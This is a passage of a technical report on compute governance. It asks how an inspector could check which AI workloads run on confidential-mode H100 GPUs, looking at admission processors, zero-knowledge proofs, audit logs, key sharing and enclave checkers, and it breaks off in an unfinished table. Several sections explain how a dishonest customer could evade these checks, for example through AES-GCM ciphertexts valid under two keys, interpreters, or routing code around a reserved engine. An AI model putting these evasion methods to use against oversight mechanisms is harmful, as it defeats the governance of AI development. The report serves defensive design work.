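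Counting chips and hours gives a cruder limit that is much harder to cheat. An A100 can do at most 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so a thousand of them would need about five years to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a US executive order that was in force until January 2025. An inspector could clear a cluster of that size without knowing what it was running, but would have to be sure that the thousand chips weren't part of a larger system. Network traffic can help with this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that the number of chips, steady use at close to full speed, and the communication patterns between them could identify the largest training runs, and that network switches could take some of the measurements.

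Outside signals can therefore support rules about scale, duration and cluster layout, and give a good indication of whether a GPU is training a model, but they can't establish that a particular program is the approved one. None of these experiments tried to distinguish an approved model from a copy of the same design with its safeguards trained away, and the two would perform almost identical operations. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists workload classification and workload verification as separate open problems. The 2026 experiments make real progress on classification but much less on verification.

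*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart, and that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as models gain more from extra computing during inference.

### Proofs from the customer

The customer knows what the ciphertext contains and could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the inspector that a statement about it is true without revealing anything else. Network engineers have tried this on a similar problem. According to APNIC's *Unpacking zero-knowledge middleboxes* (2022), many network operators resisted encrypting DNS queries, the requests that look up website addresses, because encryption stopped them from filtering domains and scanning for malware.

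*Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the user's computer send the network's filter a proof that each encrypted query obeys the rules. The filter checks the proof, which reveals only that the query complies. The method works with TLS 1.3, the standard encryption for web traffic, without changes to the servers.

Applied to a GPU, the procedure might go like this:

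1. The admission processor records the key exchange between the driver and the GPU, and then holds back an encrypted message *C*.
2. The customer proves the following statement: "I know a key *K* and a program *P* such that *K* came from this key exchange, *C* is the encryption of *P* under *K*, and *P* is on the approved list."
3. The processor checks the proof and forwards *C* if it is valid.

This would let a processor without keys enforce a rule about content. The processor could also require a proof for every message, so the customer couldn't prove things about one program while running another.

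The problem is the time and storage that the proofs require. For DNS filtering and similar uses, Grubbs and colleagues report that the filter needs only 2 to 5 milliseconds to check each proof, but the user's computer takes several seconds to create one, and tens of seconds in some applications. It may also have to store hundreds of megabytes of data. Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, in *Zombie*, call the earlier work's performance impractical. Their system does most of the proving during idle periods and takes the rest off the critical path, which they say brings the idea to "the verge of practicality". For an admission check, however, taking proofs off the critical path would mean letting some work run before the processor has checked it.

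Nobody appears to have published measurements of a proof of this kind for a GPU job, but it would be far larger than one for a DNS query. The proof has to cover the encryption of every 16-byte AES block, and a DNS query takes up a handful of blocks, while a 16-gigabyte model takes up a billion. Covering only the kernels would take less computation, since code is much smaller than weights, but then the customer could load any model. The proofs would also have to cover launch commands, because approving some code doesn't show that a later command points to it. Outsiders can't yet write these proofs because NVIDIA hasn't published the format that the CUDA driver uses.

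Some statements are also hard to prove regardless of resources. It is simple in principle to show that a program's hash is on a list, but showing that an unfamiliar program doesn't train a model requires proving something about its behaviour. Petrie and Aarne point out that there are theoretical limits on what anyone can decide about a program by analyzing its code. Researchers have also developed zero-knowledge proofs that a model produced a given output, but Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Gong and colleagues that a "hollow" model can pass such proofs using few resources, so an inspector can receive a valid proof and still not know much of what the customer is doing.

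Searching the encrypted traffic for forbidden patterns takes less computation. *BlindBox* (Sherry, Lan et al., 2015) describes a system that does this for web traffic. The sender splits the traffic into short strings and encrypts each one separately, in a form that a network filter can compare with encrypted keywords. The filter can detect where a keyword appears but can't read the rest.

Searching for known strings suits malware with a known signature better than GPU programs, because a developer can recompile a forbidden kernel until no known string remains. It would also require changing confidential mode so that the driver sends the searchable strings alongside the normal ciphertext. A dishonest customer could send strings from a harmless program instead, so NVIDIA would have to make the GPU check that the strings match what it decrypts, which only the GPU could do.

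### Opening the record later

An inspector who can't read the traffic today can keep it and ask the customer to decrypt it later. Petrie and Aarne describe a version of this for flexHEG. Hardware takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random times and stores only their hashes. In an audit, the developer produces the matching snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how each one led to the next. To protect trade secrets, the developer might keep the logs and disclose them only after an incident, like an aircraft's black box, or after a delay that makes the secrets less valuable.

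Confidential mode prevents an outside processor from taking snapshots of the GPU's memory, but the processor can still log the ciphertext on the link. At PCIe's full speed of 128 gigabytes a second, a day's traffic would come to about 11 petabytes. It is more practical for the customer to store the ciphertext while the processor keeps a running hash, updated with each message:

*new hash = H(old hash, ciphertext)*

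If the customer later changed, removed or reordered a single message, the final hash would no longer match.

The hash fixes the ciphertext but not the plaintext, because AES-GCM doesn't guarantee that a ciphertext with a valid authentication tag will decrypt properly under only one key. The tag protects against people who don't know the key, but here the person who might cheat is the customer, who knows it.

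For a message made up of *m* ciphertext blocks *C₁* to *Cₘ*, with no other authenticated data, the tag is

*tag = S + C₁·H^(m+1) + C₂·H^m + … + Cₘ·H² + L·H*

Here *L* encodes the length of the message, *H* now stands for a value that AES computes from the key alone, and *S* for one that it computes from the key and the IV. The plus sign means XOR, and the multiplication takes place in a finite field with 2^128 elements. Someone who knows two keys can compute *H* and *S* for both. Setting the two tags equal gives a single linear equation in the ciphertext blocks, so they can choose all but one block freely and solve for the remaining one.

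A dishonest customer could use this to send a forbidden program. The customer encrypts the program under the real session key and chooses 16 bytes that the program never uses so that the tag is also valid under a second key. The GPU accepts the message and runs the program. In the audit, the customer hands over the second key. The tag is valid, and the message decrypts to a different plaintext. Much of this plaintext would look random, but so does a lot of compressed data. With more effort, the customer could make some blocks meaningful under one key and the rest meaningful under the other.

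The log therefore has to fix the key as well, which it can do by including the key exchange. In the textbook exchange, the driver sends *g^a* mod *p*, and the processor can record that value along with the GPU's signed reply. For the audit, the customer reveals *a*. The auditor checks that *a* gives the recorded value, computes the shared secret, derives the session keys from it, and decrypts the log. Any *a* that matches the recorded value gives the same secret, so the customer can't substitute another key. Grubbs and colleagues faced a similar problem with web traffic and designed zero-knowledge proofs specifically for TLS 1.3 session keys.

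This arrangement has drawbacks for honest customers. Software normally deletes *a* once the session has started, so that nobody can decrypt the traffic afterwards. A customer subject to audits would have to keep it, and a thief who obtained both *a* and the stored ciphertext could read everything. Revealing *a* also lets the auditor decrypt the entire session, even to answer a question about only one program. The customer could instead offer a zero-knowledge proof about part of the log, and slow proofs would matter less here because no job has to wait for them. In a server with several GPUs, the log would also lack the data they exchanged over NVLink, and an auditor might have to repeat the computation to recover it.

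Above all, an audit finds violations only after they have happened. By the time anyone opens the log, the customer may have finished training a forbidden model and copied it elsewhere. That may be acceptable if the threat of discovery deters people, but an audit can't block a workload before it runs, as admission control would. A customer might also claim to have lost *a*. The rule-setter would have to treat this as a violation in itself, and the processor could help enforce that rule by refusing new sessions until the customer opens the old one.

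## What happens if the admission processor is given the keys?

An admission processor has to decide before the job runs, so it needs the keys when the session starts, whereas an auditor can wait for the customer to open the record. The processor can get the keys in two ways. Under key sharing, the customer sends it copies of the session keys. With split sessions, the customer's encrypted session ends at the processor, which opens another one with the GPU. Both put the processor inside the customer's trust boundary, but they differ in how much damage a compromised processor could do.

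### Why the customer's software has to cooperate

Only the GPU and the customer's driver hold the keys, and the admission processor can't get them by recording the key exchange. No published description of the H100 mentions a way to make the GPU export them, so the driver has to release them unless NVIDIA changes the GPU's firmware.

The change to the driver could be fairly small. Gu and colleagues found that the closed-source CUDA driver gets its keys from NVIDIA's open-source kernel-mode driver. A modified kernel-mode driver could therefore send both drivers' keys to the processor. The processor would also need to identify the channel each message belongs to, because each channel keeps its own message count. The processor can't make the customer install the modified driver, but it can block all work until the keys arrive.

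A dishonest customer might send the processor a false key. As in an audit, a message that is valid under two keys would let the GPU run one version while the processor reads another. The attack fails if the processor requires programs to match a list exactly, because the version it decrypts with the false key would look largely random and match nothing. The attack could work against a scan for forbidden patterns, or on model weights, which already look fairly random.

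The processor can rule out false keys if the customer reveals its secret number *a* from the key exchange, but this would give the processor all 44 keys. The customer therefore can't easily prove that one key is genuine without handing over the rest. A zero-knowledge proof could make this possible, and a slow proof would be tolerable if the customer needed only one per session. NVIDIA could also have the GPU sign a hash of each key when the session opens.

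### Key sharing, step by step

Nobody appears to have built this for an H100, but the procedure might go like this:

1. The CPU and the GPU attest to the customer in the usual way, and the driver agrees on session keys with the GPU.
2. The customer's virtual machine sends the processor a random number. The processor returns a report, signed with its own hardware key, that contains this number and measurements of its firmware and rules.
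3. The virtual machine compares the measurements with reference values, such as hashes of open-source code that an auditor has compiled.
4. If they match, the virtual machine opens a separate encrypted channel to the processor and sends it the session keys.
5. The processor decrypts a copy of each message and checks it. If the message passes, the processor forwards the original ciphertext to the GPU.
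6. When the session ends, the driver, the GPU and the processor all erase their keys.

The customer keeps its direct session with the GPU and can still verify that the GPU is genuine and has the right firmware. It can also verify which software the processor was running at the time of the report, but it cannot see what the processor later does with the keys.

A compromised processor could read everything the keys protect, including messages from earlier in the session. To expose that data to the host operator, it would only need to leak the AES keys, which are 32 bytes each, because the operator can already save all the ciphertext from the staging buffer.

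### A key that reads can also forge

The admission processor only needs to read messages, but AES-GCM has no read-only key. The sender and the receiver use the same key, so anyone who can decrypt a message with it can also create a valid one.

Suppose the driver sends a program *P* as ciphertext *C*, and the processor wants the GPU to run a different program *P′* of the same length. Because encryption only combines the plaintext with a stream of bits, the processor can send

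*C′ = C* XOR *P* XOR *P′*

It then derives the authentication tag's two secret values, *H* and *S*, from the key and the IV, and uses them to compute a new tag. It replaces the old message with the new one under the same IV, so the GPU's message count stays correct. The GPU accepts *P′*, and the driver receives no error.

A compromised processor could therefore alter the hospital's diagnostic model or patient scans as well as read them. The GPU's attestation report wouldn't show the change, because its measurements don't cover the customer's programs or data.

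The ability to forge messages also makes the processor's reports weaker evidence. If it reports that a customer sent a forbidden program, and produces the ciphertext with a valid tag, the customer can reply that the processor wrote the message itself. The tag can't show which of them wrote it because both had the key.

Even an honest processor can't safely edit a job under key sharing. If it removed a forbidden kernel and re-encrypted the rest under the same key and IV, a host that watched both sides of the processor could exploit the repeated IV to obtain the XOR of the two plaintexts. The two tags would also share the same *S*. If the messages have *m* blocks and differ only in block *i*, then

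*tag* XOR *tag′ = (Cᵢ* XOR *Cᵢ′)·H^(m+2−i)*

The host knows every value here except *H*, so it can solve for *H* and then alter later messages under that key without detection. An honest processor should therefore only forward or block messages.

FlexHEG has a similar weakness. In the design by Petrie and Aarne, each device encrypts everything it sends with a single key and shares that key with every intended recipient. A compromised recipient could then read or forge traffic from that sender. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the sender occasionally sign a hash of its past messages with a private key that the recipients don't have. On a GPU server, the driver would sign the hash and the GPU would check the signature. The GPU would detect a forgery at the next signature, but by then it might already have run the altered program. NVIDIA would also have to add the check to the GPU.

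### Can the customer release only some of the keys?

An H100 has 44 separate keys, so a customer might hope to release only the ones that protect its programs. To check a program before it runs, the admission processor needs both the code, which probably goes through a copy engine, and the launch command, which probably goes through SEC2 or a similar engine.

All channels on one copy engine share one key for each direction. If the same engine carries the hospital's code and its scans, the key that decrypts the code also decrypts the scans. This is an inference from the published list of keys and from Gu and colleagues' reasoning about the closed-source CUDA driver. Nobody has confirmed it by releasing a key and testing what it decrypts.

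**Reserving an engine.** NVIDIA could change the CUDA driver to send all code through one of the eight copy engines and all input data through the others. The customer would then give the admission processor only the key for the code engine. If the rule required approved models, the weights could go through that engine too, and the input data would stay hidden.

This would work well for an honest customer, but a dishonest one could send a forbidden program through a data engine and then launch it. The processor might notice that the launch command pointed to an unfamiliar address, but the customer could also use a permitted kernel to copy the forbidden code over approved code already in the GPU's memory. Forbidden code could also enter through the kernel drivers, which copy data to the GPU under their own keys. To enforce the rule, the GPU itself would have to refuse to run any code that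 hadn't arrived through the reserved engine, and no published H100 feature does this.

Withholding the device-to-host keys from the admission processor requires no change to the GPU, which already uses different keys for each direction. Without the device-to-host keys, the processor can't read the results or forge them on their way to the customer.

However, the protection is weaker than it looks. A processor that can read the hospital's model and scans could leak them to someone who could then run the model on the scans and get much the same diagnoses. Large training runs are better protected, because an attacker would have to repeat the training to obtain the final weights. A compromised processor could also forge a kernel that signals secrets through the size or timing of its encrypted transfers. This would be slow, but could be enough to leak something short, like a password.

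Releasing only some of the keys limits what the processor learns about honest customers, but each key the customer withholds leaves a route the processor can't check. More GPUs make this worse. Gu and colleagues expect each pair of GPUs to need its own keys for the data they exchange, and a server with eight GPUs has 28 pairs. To check that traffic, the processor would need those keys as well as access to the NVLink connections.

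### Split sessions, step by step

With split sessions, the processor takes the driver's usual place in the exchange with the GPU:

1. The processor opens an encrypted session with the GPU and checks the GPU's certificates and measurements.
2. The processor attests to the customer's virtual machine, and the two agree on a different set of keys.
3. The virtual machine encrypts each message for the processor, which decrypts and checks it.
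4. If the message passes, the processor encrypts it again with the GPU's keys and sends it on. Results come back the same way.

The GPU's identity key normally prevents this interception, but here the customer has agreed to it. NVIDIA's driver would have to accept the processor's certificate instead of the GPU's.

The customer now has direct evidence only about the processor. It can ask the processor to pass on a signed report from the GPU that includes a fresh random number to show the report is new. But this shows only that the processor can reach a genuine GPU. The customer still has to trust the processor to run the work on that GPU and to encrypt the connection to it.

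Companies that inspect their employees' web traffic often use the same method. They install a certificate on each employee's computer so that a network filter can impersonate every website, decrypt the traffic, and open a second connection to the real site. Naylor, Schomp and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-Context TLS (mcTLS)*, call this Split TLS and point out that the user has no guarantees beyond the first connection. The filter can also read and change all the data, although many filters need much less access.

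A compromised processor could do more damage here than under key sharing. It could read and alter all traffic in both directions. It could also send the work to a different machine, or to a GPU with confidential mode switched off, and falsely report to the customer that nothing was wrong.

Split sessions have advantages for the rule-setter, though. Everything on the link has to pass through the processor as plaintext, so the customer can't send a false key or hide a program on a channel the processor can't read. The processor can also edit jobs safely, since it uses different keys on each side. A rule-setter would probably prefer split sessions if it mainly distrusts customers, while a customer who mainly distrusts the inspector would prefer key sharing.

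Middlebox TLS (mbTLS), a later protocol for web traffic, combines parts of both. As *Modelling Agent-Skipping Attacks in Message Forwarding Protocols* (2022) describes it, the two endpoints first set up a secure channel. They then give each intermediary two session keys, one for the connection on each side, and the intermediary re-encrypts each message as it passes. On a GPU server, this would let the customer attest the GPU directly and let the processor edit jobs without reusing an IV. The processor could still forge messages. Naylor et al. (2017), who designed mbTLS, argue that sessions with more than two parties cannot have certain combinations of security properties at once.

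### Separating reading from writing

The earlier protocol, mcTLS, does provide read-only access. It divides a session into "contexts", such as one for the headers of a web page and another for its contents, and gives each context its own keys. There are three levels of access:

- **Readers** have a key that decrypts the context, and a key for checking that no outsider has changed it.
- **Writers** also have a key that lets them make authorized changes.
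- **Endpoints**, meaning the user's computer and the website, share a further key that no intermediary has.

Every message carries three authentication codes, one for each level. A reader that alters a message can't produce a valid writer code, so the receiving endpoint detects the change. A writer that alters a message can produce a valid writer code, but the original endpoint code no longer matches, so the receiver knows an authorized intermediary made the change.

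Access also requires both endpoints to agree. Each creates half of every context key, and an intermediary needs both halves. Naylor and colleagues give the example of a bank that withholds its half to prevent any intermediary from reading its customers' sessions.

A GPU version could have separate contexts for code, launch commands, weights, inputs and results. The hospital might give the processor the reader keys for the code, launch commands and weights, but no access to the scans or diagnoses. A simpler version would keep AES-GCM and add a second authentication code to each message, computed with a key that only the virtual machine and the GPU hold. The processor could then decrypt a message but not replace it. Either version would need changes to NVIDIA's driver and the GPU.

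The H100 already has separate keys for encrypting and signing messages to SEC2, which looks similar. But Gu and colleagues describe the driver as either signing or encrypting the data it sends there. If an encrypted message has no separate signature, anyone with the encryption key can still forge it.

Even with mcTLS, a compromised reader could leak what it reads. Naylor and colleagues assume that participants don't share keys or data outside the protocol, because no protocol can prevent such sharing, and they suggest remote attestation where this matters. A dishonest customer could also put a forbidden program in the context for scans, a context the processor can't read, so the GPU would have to refuse to run anything from it.

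If two rival governments each had a processor on the link, they would share the same reader key. Either one could then alter what the other saw without the other noticing, although the GPU would reject the altered message. Naylor and colleagues suggest solving this with separate codes for each reader or with digital signatures.

mcTLS also had flaws. *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (2020) mentions two that other researchers found, and attributes them to the lack of formal verification, a mathematical proof that a protocol has the intended properties. A GPU version would need such a proof before customers had good reason to rely on it.

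### Trusted hardware on the path to the accelerator

Several research groups have designed trusted hardware on or near the path to an accelerator. They wanted to protect customers from the host, so none of the four systems below checks work against a rule-setter's list. But the systems show what an admission processor might add to the trust boundary and how much it might slow the work.

**HIX**, which Jang and colleagues proposed in 2019, changes the connection between the CPU and its devices so that the host's operating system can't interfere with the GPU. The customer has to trust the modified CPU and a protected region on it created with Intel's SGX. Gu and colleagues note that HIX doesn't protect against physical attacks on the PCIe link or the GPU's memory.

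Graviton, which Volos and colleagues proposed in 2018, puts the protection inside the GPU by modifying its command processor, the part that receives and carries out commands. This places the command processor inside the trust boundary. Because NVIDIA's GPUs are proprietary, the researchers couldn't build the modified chip and evaluated the design by emulation instead.

**HETEE**, described in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019), is closer to an admission processor. It places a security controller and ordinary GPUs inside a tamper-resistant box. The customer sends encrypted and signed work to the controller, which decrypts it and runs it on a GPU. The controller uses PCIe switches to disconnect that GPU from the host while the GPU handles confidential work. Afterwards, the controller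 wipes the GPU and can return it to the host for ordinary use.

The prototype used a programmable chip as the controller and reduced throughput by an average of 12.34% for inference and 9.87% for training. The controller ran the GPU driver and CUDA, so the customer had to trust a lot of software. The final version, described in *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2020), moved most of that software to small separate servers and left the controller with only security management. Its throughput loss on ResNet152, an image-recognition network, was at most 2.17% for inference and 0.95% for training.

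**ccAI** (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent of the four and the closest match. It puts a controller between the PCIe bus and an accelerator that has no encryption of its own. Software in the customer's virtual machine encrypts the work, and the controller decrypts it and passes plaintext to the accelerator. A sealed chassis holds the controller and the accelerator, and readings from its pressure and temperature sensors feed into the attestation report.

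The controller examines every PCIe packet and does one of four things: block it, decrypt it and check its integrity, check its integrity only, or let it through unchanged. It chooses based on details such as the packet's sender, destination and type. An admission processor could add a check on the decrypted contents at the same point.

Wang and colleagues built the controller on a programmable chip and tested it with five accelerators from three companies, including NVIDIA's A100. It added 3,100 lines of code to each virtual machine. The controller used about 219,000 of the chip's look-up tables, the small units that carry out logic. About 80% of these handled packets, including encryption and integrity checks, while the filter that decides what to do with each packet used 5%. Adding simple rules might therefore not enlarge the controller much, but a rule that required it to analyze programs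 could.

ccAI increased response times by 0.05% to 5.67% when the language model Llama 2 ran on an A100. Before the researchers batched messages and used faster encryption on the CPU, responses took roughly eight to ten times as long. The tests covered inference on single accelerators, so the figures may not hold for a training run that constantly moves data between many GPUs.

In HETEE and ccAI, the controller protects the customer from the host and could also inspect workloads. A customer with older GPUs has to trust the controller anyway to get any confidentiality, but a customer with an H100 already has encryption that reaches the GPU, so an admission processor adds another device to trust.

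### What the inspection would cost

Confidential mode slows some work even without an inspector. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it increased measures such as response time on an H100 by more than 20%. They say ccAI affects throughput about as much as the H100's confidential mode does. These comparisons are rough, because the studies didn't use the same hardware and workloads.

The slowdown depends heavily on how much data crosses the link. The CPU has to encrypt everything that goes through the staging buffer. NVIDIA measured this at roughly 4 gigabytes a second when it released the feature. A 16-gigabyte model would take about 4 seconds to load at that speed, compared with a quarter of a second at the link's full speed of 64 gigabytes a second in each direction. Once the model is in the GPU's memory, a chatbot sends and receives little data, so the delay matters less.

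An admission processor that only had to keep up with this encrypted traffic could be fairly slow. If future machines encrypt the link in hardware, it would need to work at close to the link's full speed. Petrie and Aarne estimate the computing power this would take. They assume about 50 operations to encrypt each byte with AES-256 and another 25 to authenticate it, and compare the total with the 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations that an H100 can do each second:

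*share of the H100's operations = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)*

| Traffic to encrypt | Gigabytes per second | Share of an H100's operations |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 | 3% |
| GPU memory | 3,000 | 11% |

For PCIe, the formula gives 128 × 10^9 × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15) = 0.0048, or about 0.5%. Petrie and Aarne state this result, but the formula they print with it uses 3,000 gigabytes a second, which is the memory bandwidth and would give 11%.

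Under key sharing, the processor decrypts each message once, so 0.5% is about right. With split sessions, it decrypts and re-encrypts each message, which doubles the work to about 1%. A read-only design with a second authentication code would take about 0.65%, because each byte needs 25 more operations.

Half a percent of an H100 is still almost 10 trillion operations a second, which is a lot for a small processor that outsiders are supposed to be able to audit. The processor would need dedicated encryption hardware, which exists. Petrie and Aarne point to network cards that encrypt traffic as it passes and handle up to 100 gigabytes a second. They also note that AES-GCM allows a device to compute the stream of bits used for decryption before the data arrives, so decryption adds almost no delay.

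The rule check could add more. To confirm that a 16-gigabyte model is on an approved list, the processor has to hash all of it, and it can't finish the hash until the last byte arrives. It wouldn't have to store the model while it waited, because it could forward the weights to the GPU as they came in and hold back only the launch command until the hash matched.

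## Can the check run inside the customer's protected environment instead?

The customer's virtual machine holds each job as plaintext before the driver encrypts it. A checking program there could read the job and send out only a verdict, so no device on the link would need the session keys. But customers normally control their own virtual machines and could remove the checker or send work around it. The rule-setter therefore needs proof that the checker is running and that all work passes through it.

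### EnGarde: checking a program inside a CPU enclave

This problem first came up with Intel's SGX, a CPU feature that lets a program create an enclave, a region of memory that even the operating system can't read. Cloud companies could no longer scan what ran inside, so a customer could use an enclave to control a network of hacked computers. In 2017, Nguyen and Ganapathy, in *EnGarde*, proposed a solution. They considered having a trusted third party inspect the code, but the cloud and the customer might not agree on one, and a government could subpoena it. Their replacement is a checking program, also called EnGarde, whose code both sides can read. It works like this:

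1. The customer and the cloud agree on the rules, and each rule becomes a module of checking code.
2. The cloud creates a new enclave containing only EnGarde and its modules. The hardware signs a measurement of the enclave, which both sides verify.
3. The customer agrees on a key with the enclave and sends the program in encrypted blocks.
4. EnGarde decrypts the program and rejects it if any page of memory mixes code with data. It then disassembles the code, which means translating the raw bytes back into individual instructions.
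5. The modules check the instructions. If the program fails, EnGarde informs the cloud, which can stop it from running.
6. If the program passes, EnGarde gives the host a list of the pages that contain code. The host makes those pages executable but not writable, makes all other pages writable but not executable, and prevents the customer from adding to the enclave.

Because of the last step, EnGarde has to inspect the program only once. The cloud learns the verdict and the addresses of the code pages, from which it can estimate the program's length. If the cloud falsely claims that a program failed, the customer can find out by running the same checker.

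Nguyen and Ganapathy wrote modules for three rules. The first module checks that the program uses a particular version of a standard code library, by hashing each function that the program calls directly and comparing the result with a list of known hashes. The other two check that the compiler added certain protections against hacking. None of the modules is designed to determine what a program is for.

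EnGarde requires the customer's code to follow formatting rules that make disassembly unambiguous, and the three modules also need a table of function names. It can reject programs that don't meet these conditions. Nguyen and Ganapathy also assume that nobody has obfuscated the code to make it hard to analyze, though a dishonest customer would have good reason to. They leave covert channels to future research, so their threat model doesn't cover a checker that leaks information through, for example, the timing of its verdict.

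The ban on adding code later also has a gap, because it blocks only new machine code. An approved program could be an interpreter, which reads instructions from its data and carries them out. A Python interpreter would pass an inspection of its machine code and could then run any script the customer sent. A rule-setter would have to forbid interpreters or have the checker approve the scripts too.

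The prototype ran on an emulator, partly because the SGX processors of the time couldn't change the permissions on an enclave's pages in hardware. Its timings are therefore estimates that assume 10,000 processor cycles for each special SGX instruction. For the web server Nginx, which has about 262,000 instructions, EnGarde would take 198 milliseconds to disassemble the code and about 374 milliseconds to check the library rule. After these checks, the program runs at its normal speed.

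### Moving the hard work to the compiler

A checker that has to analyze arbitrary programs can become large and hard to audit. *Confidential Attestation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020) keeps its checker small by leaving most of the work to a compiler outside the enclave. In one example, a drug company wants to search a hospital's records for patients who could join a trial. The company won't reveal its search program, and the hospital needs to know the program can't leak the records.

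Liu and colleagues base their method on proof-carrying code, in which a program's author supplies a proof that the program obeys a rule and the recipient only has to check the proof. Formal proofs can be a thousand times longer than the code, so the method instead uses extra instructions inside the program, which Liu and colleagues call security annotations.

Suppose the rule is that the program must never write outside the enclave. The compiler inserts an annotation before every instruction that writes to memory. The annotation is a few instructions that stop the program if the write's destination is outside the enclave's boundaries. The compiler also lists every possible target of an indirect jump. Inside the enclave, the checker confirms that every write has its annotation and that no jump can skip one. Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the checker rejects the program if an annotation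 is missing.

The trusted software had fewer than 2,000 lines, plus some libraries. Liu and colleagues tested it on real SGX hardware with ten standard benchmarks. The rules on memory and jumps slowed the programs by 0.3% to 25%. Another rule, which limits one class of side-channel attacks, raised the largest slowdown to 39.8%. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 23%, which doesn't match these results.

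The enclave also restricts what can leave it. The hospital could let the drug company receive only a single bit, showing whether any suitable patients exist. The enclave could limit a rule-setter's verdict in the same way.

Liu and colleagues don't check whether a program does what its author claims, but they say their system can enforce other kinds of rules. To enforce a limit on training size, the compiler might add a counter to every large matrix multiplication, and the checker would confirm that no counter was missing. Nobody appears to have built this for GPU programs.

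### Honeycomb: checking GPU programs as they load

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to GPUs. It checks that each customer's kernels stay within permitted areas of GPU memory, so that customers who distrust each other can share one GPU.

The application runs in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor, which divides the machine into privilege levels. A security monitor runs at the highest level, above the customer's operating system and programs, so the operating system can't change the monitor or write directly to the GPU's command queue. When a program loads a kernel, the monitor validates the machine code and copies it to GPU memory that the program can't modify. Every launch also goes through the monitor, which accepts only validated kernels.

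To validate a kernel, Honeycomb works out which addresses each memory instruction could reach. Take a kernel that fills a list with copies of one number, using 128 blocks of 256 threads. Thread *t* of block *g* writes four bytes at

*address = base + 4 × (256g + t)*

The value of *g* runs from 0 to 127 and *t* from 0 to 255, so the kernel can write only to the 131,072 bytes that start at *base*. The validator doesn't know *base* in advance, because the program supplies it at launch. The kernel therefore comes with the condition that *base* must leave enough room below the top of the customer's private region. The validator uses this condition in its analysis, and the monitor checks the actual value of *base* before each launch.

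This method fails if an address depends on a value stored in memory, as when a kernel reads one list to decide where to write in another. The developer then has to add a check that runs inside the kernel. The validator also rejects code that modifies itself or jumps to an address it computes while running.

Mai and colleagues tested 23 applications on an AMD graphics card. NanoGPT, a small program for training language models, took the longest to validate, at 162 milliseconds for 73 kernels. It then ran at its normal speed, while the language model BERT ran about 2% slower. Programs that launch many short kernels lose more time, because launching an empty kernel took about 25 microseconds instead of 13. The prototype was incomplete because AMD's memory encryption was off for the virtual machine that contained the GPU driver.

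A kernel that passes these checks could still be part of a forbidden job. Matrix multiplication kernels contained more than 70% of the instructions in the neural-network applications, which included both training and inference. The training program also used a sorting kernel to process gradients, the values used to adjust the model. That kernel may be an unreliable sign of training, because Mai and colleagues suggest that a different sorting method could replace it. To recognize training, a checker would have to track which kernels run, in what order and on what data. Every launch is visible to the monitor, which makes it a good place for such a rule, but Honeycomb doesn't have one.

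Adapting Honeycomb to an H100 would require significant changes. The validator reads AMD machine code, so it would need a new decoder. On an H100, the driver inside the customer's operating system holds the session keys, and anyone who controls that system could use them to send unchecked kernels. The monitor would have to hold the keys instead and encrypt the work. Customers might also have to change their software. Mai and colleagues found it harder to make PyTorch, a standard AI programming library, use the validated kernels than to write the conditions for them. They eventually modified the software that loads kernels instead.

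### The double-blind evaluation pilot

In 2026, a group of organizations used an H100 to run an AI evaluation in which one side wanted to keep the model secret and the other wanted to keep the test questions secret. Google announced the pilot in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail.

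The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with unreleased questions from the benchmark organization MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own questions about harmful content. Google wanted to protect the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluators wanted to keep their questions out of future training data, since a model that has already seen a test can score misleadingly well. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the responses.

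OpenMined is a non-profit that develops PySyft, the software that coordinated the pilot. Both parties check a signed measurement of the protected environment and then upload their code, model and questions. PySyft runs nothing until both parties have approved the code. They can also agree in advance on who receives the results.

Each party may want to hide part of its code as well, which makes approval harder. Even secret AI code consists mostly of calls to public libraries, so Trask and colleagues' solution lets a party redact a section of its code if that section calls only methods on an allowlist, such as PyTorch's method for adding two arrays of numbers. None of the permitted methods can send data over a network or write it to a place from which it would be sent. A tool called syft-restrict checks the redacted sections, and the other party receives proof of the result along with the readable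 code.

The allowlist can limit where data goes without limiting what the code computes. A rule-setter could leave methods that calculate gradients off the list, but a developer could rebuild them from array addition and multiplication, which are enough to write a training program. Redacted code can also hide information in results that it is allowed to produce, so it matters who receives those results.

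The pilot also fell short of the full design. Google's software for running the model used proprietary methods, and replacing them would have taken too much work, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or confine it to the allowlist, a limit it knowingly accepted. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the guest operating system and get the same measurement, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, and the machine was in Google's cloud, so the evaluators still had to trust Google not to access their questions. The pilot provides stronger evidence that organizations will put real secrets into a shared environment than it does that allowlists can confine a commercial model's code.

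Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing overhead. Their overhead figure of less than 5% comes from an earlier NVIDIA article, not from measurements during the pilot.

Medical researchers use a simpler version of this arrangement. IT Brief reports that MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, runs on H100s in Google's cloud and makes patient data available only after the system proves that approved code is running. The hospital can enforce its conditions because the program needs its data. A regulator usually has no data to withhold, so it needs another way to stop unapproved work.

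### Where to put the checker

A checker that keeps the work secret from outsiders could run in the customer's virtual machine, in a separate enclave, or on the GPU.

| Location | What the checker can read | How a dishonest customer might avoid it | Who could build it for an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
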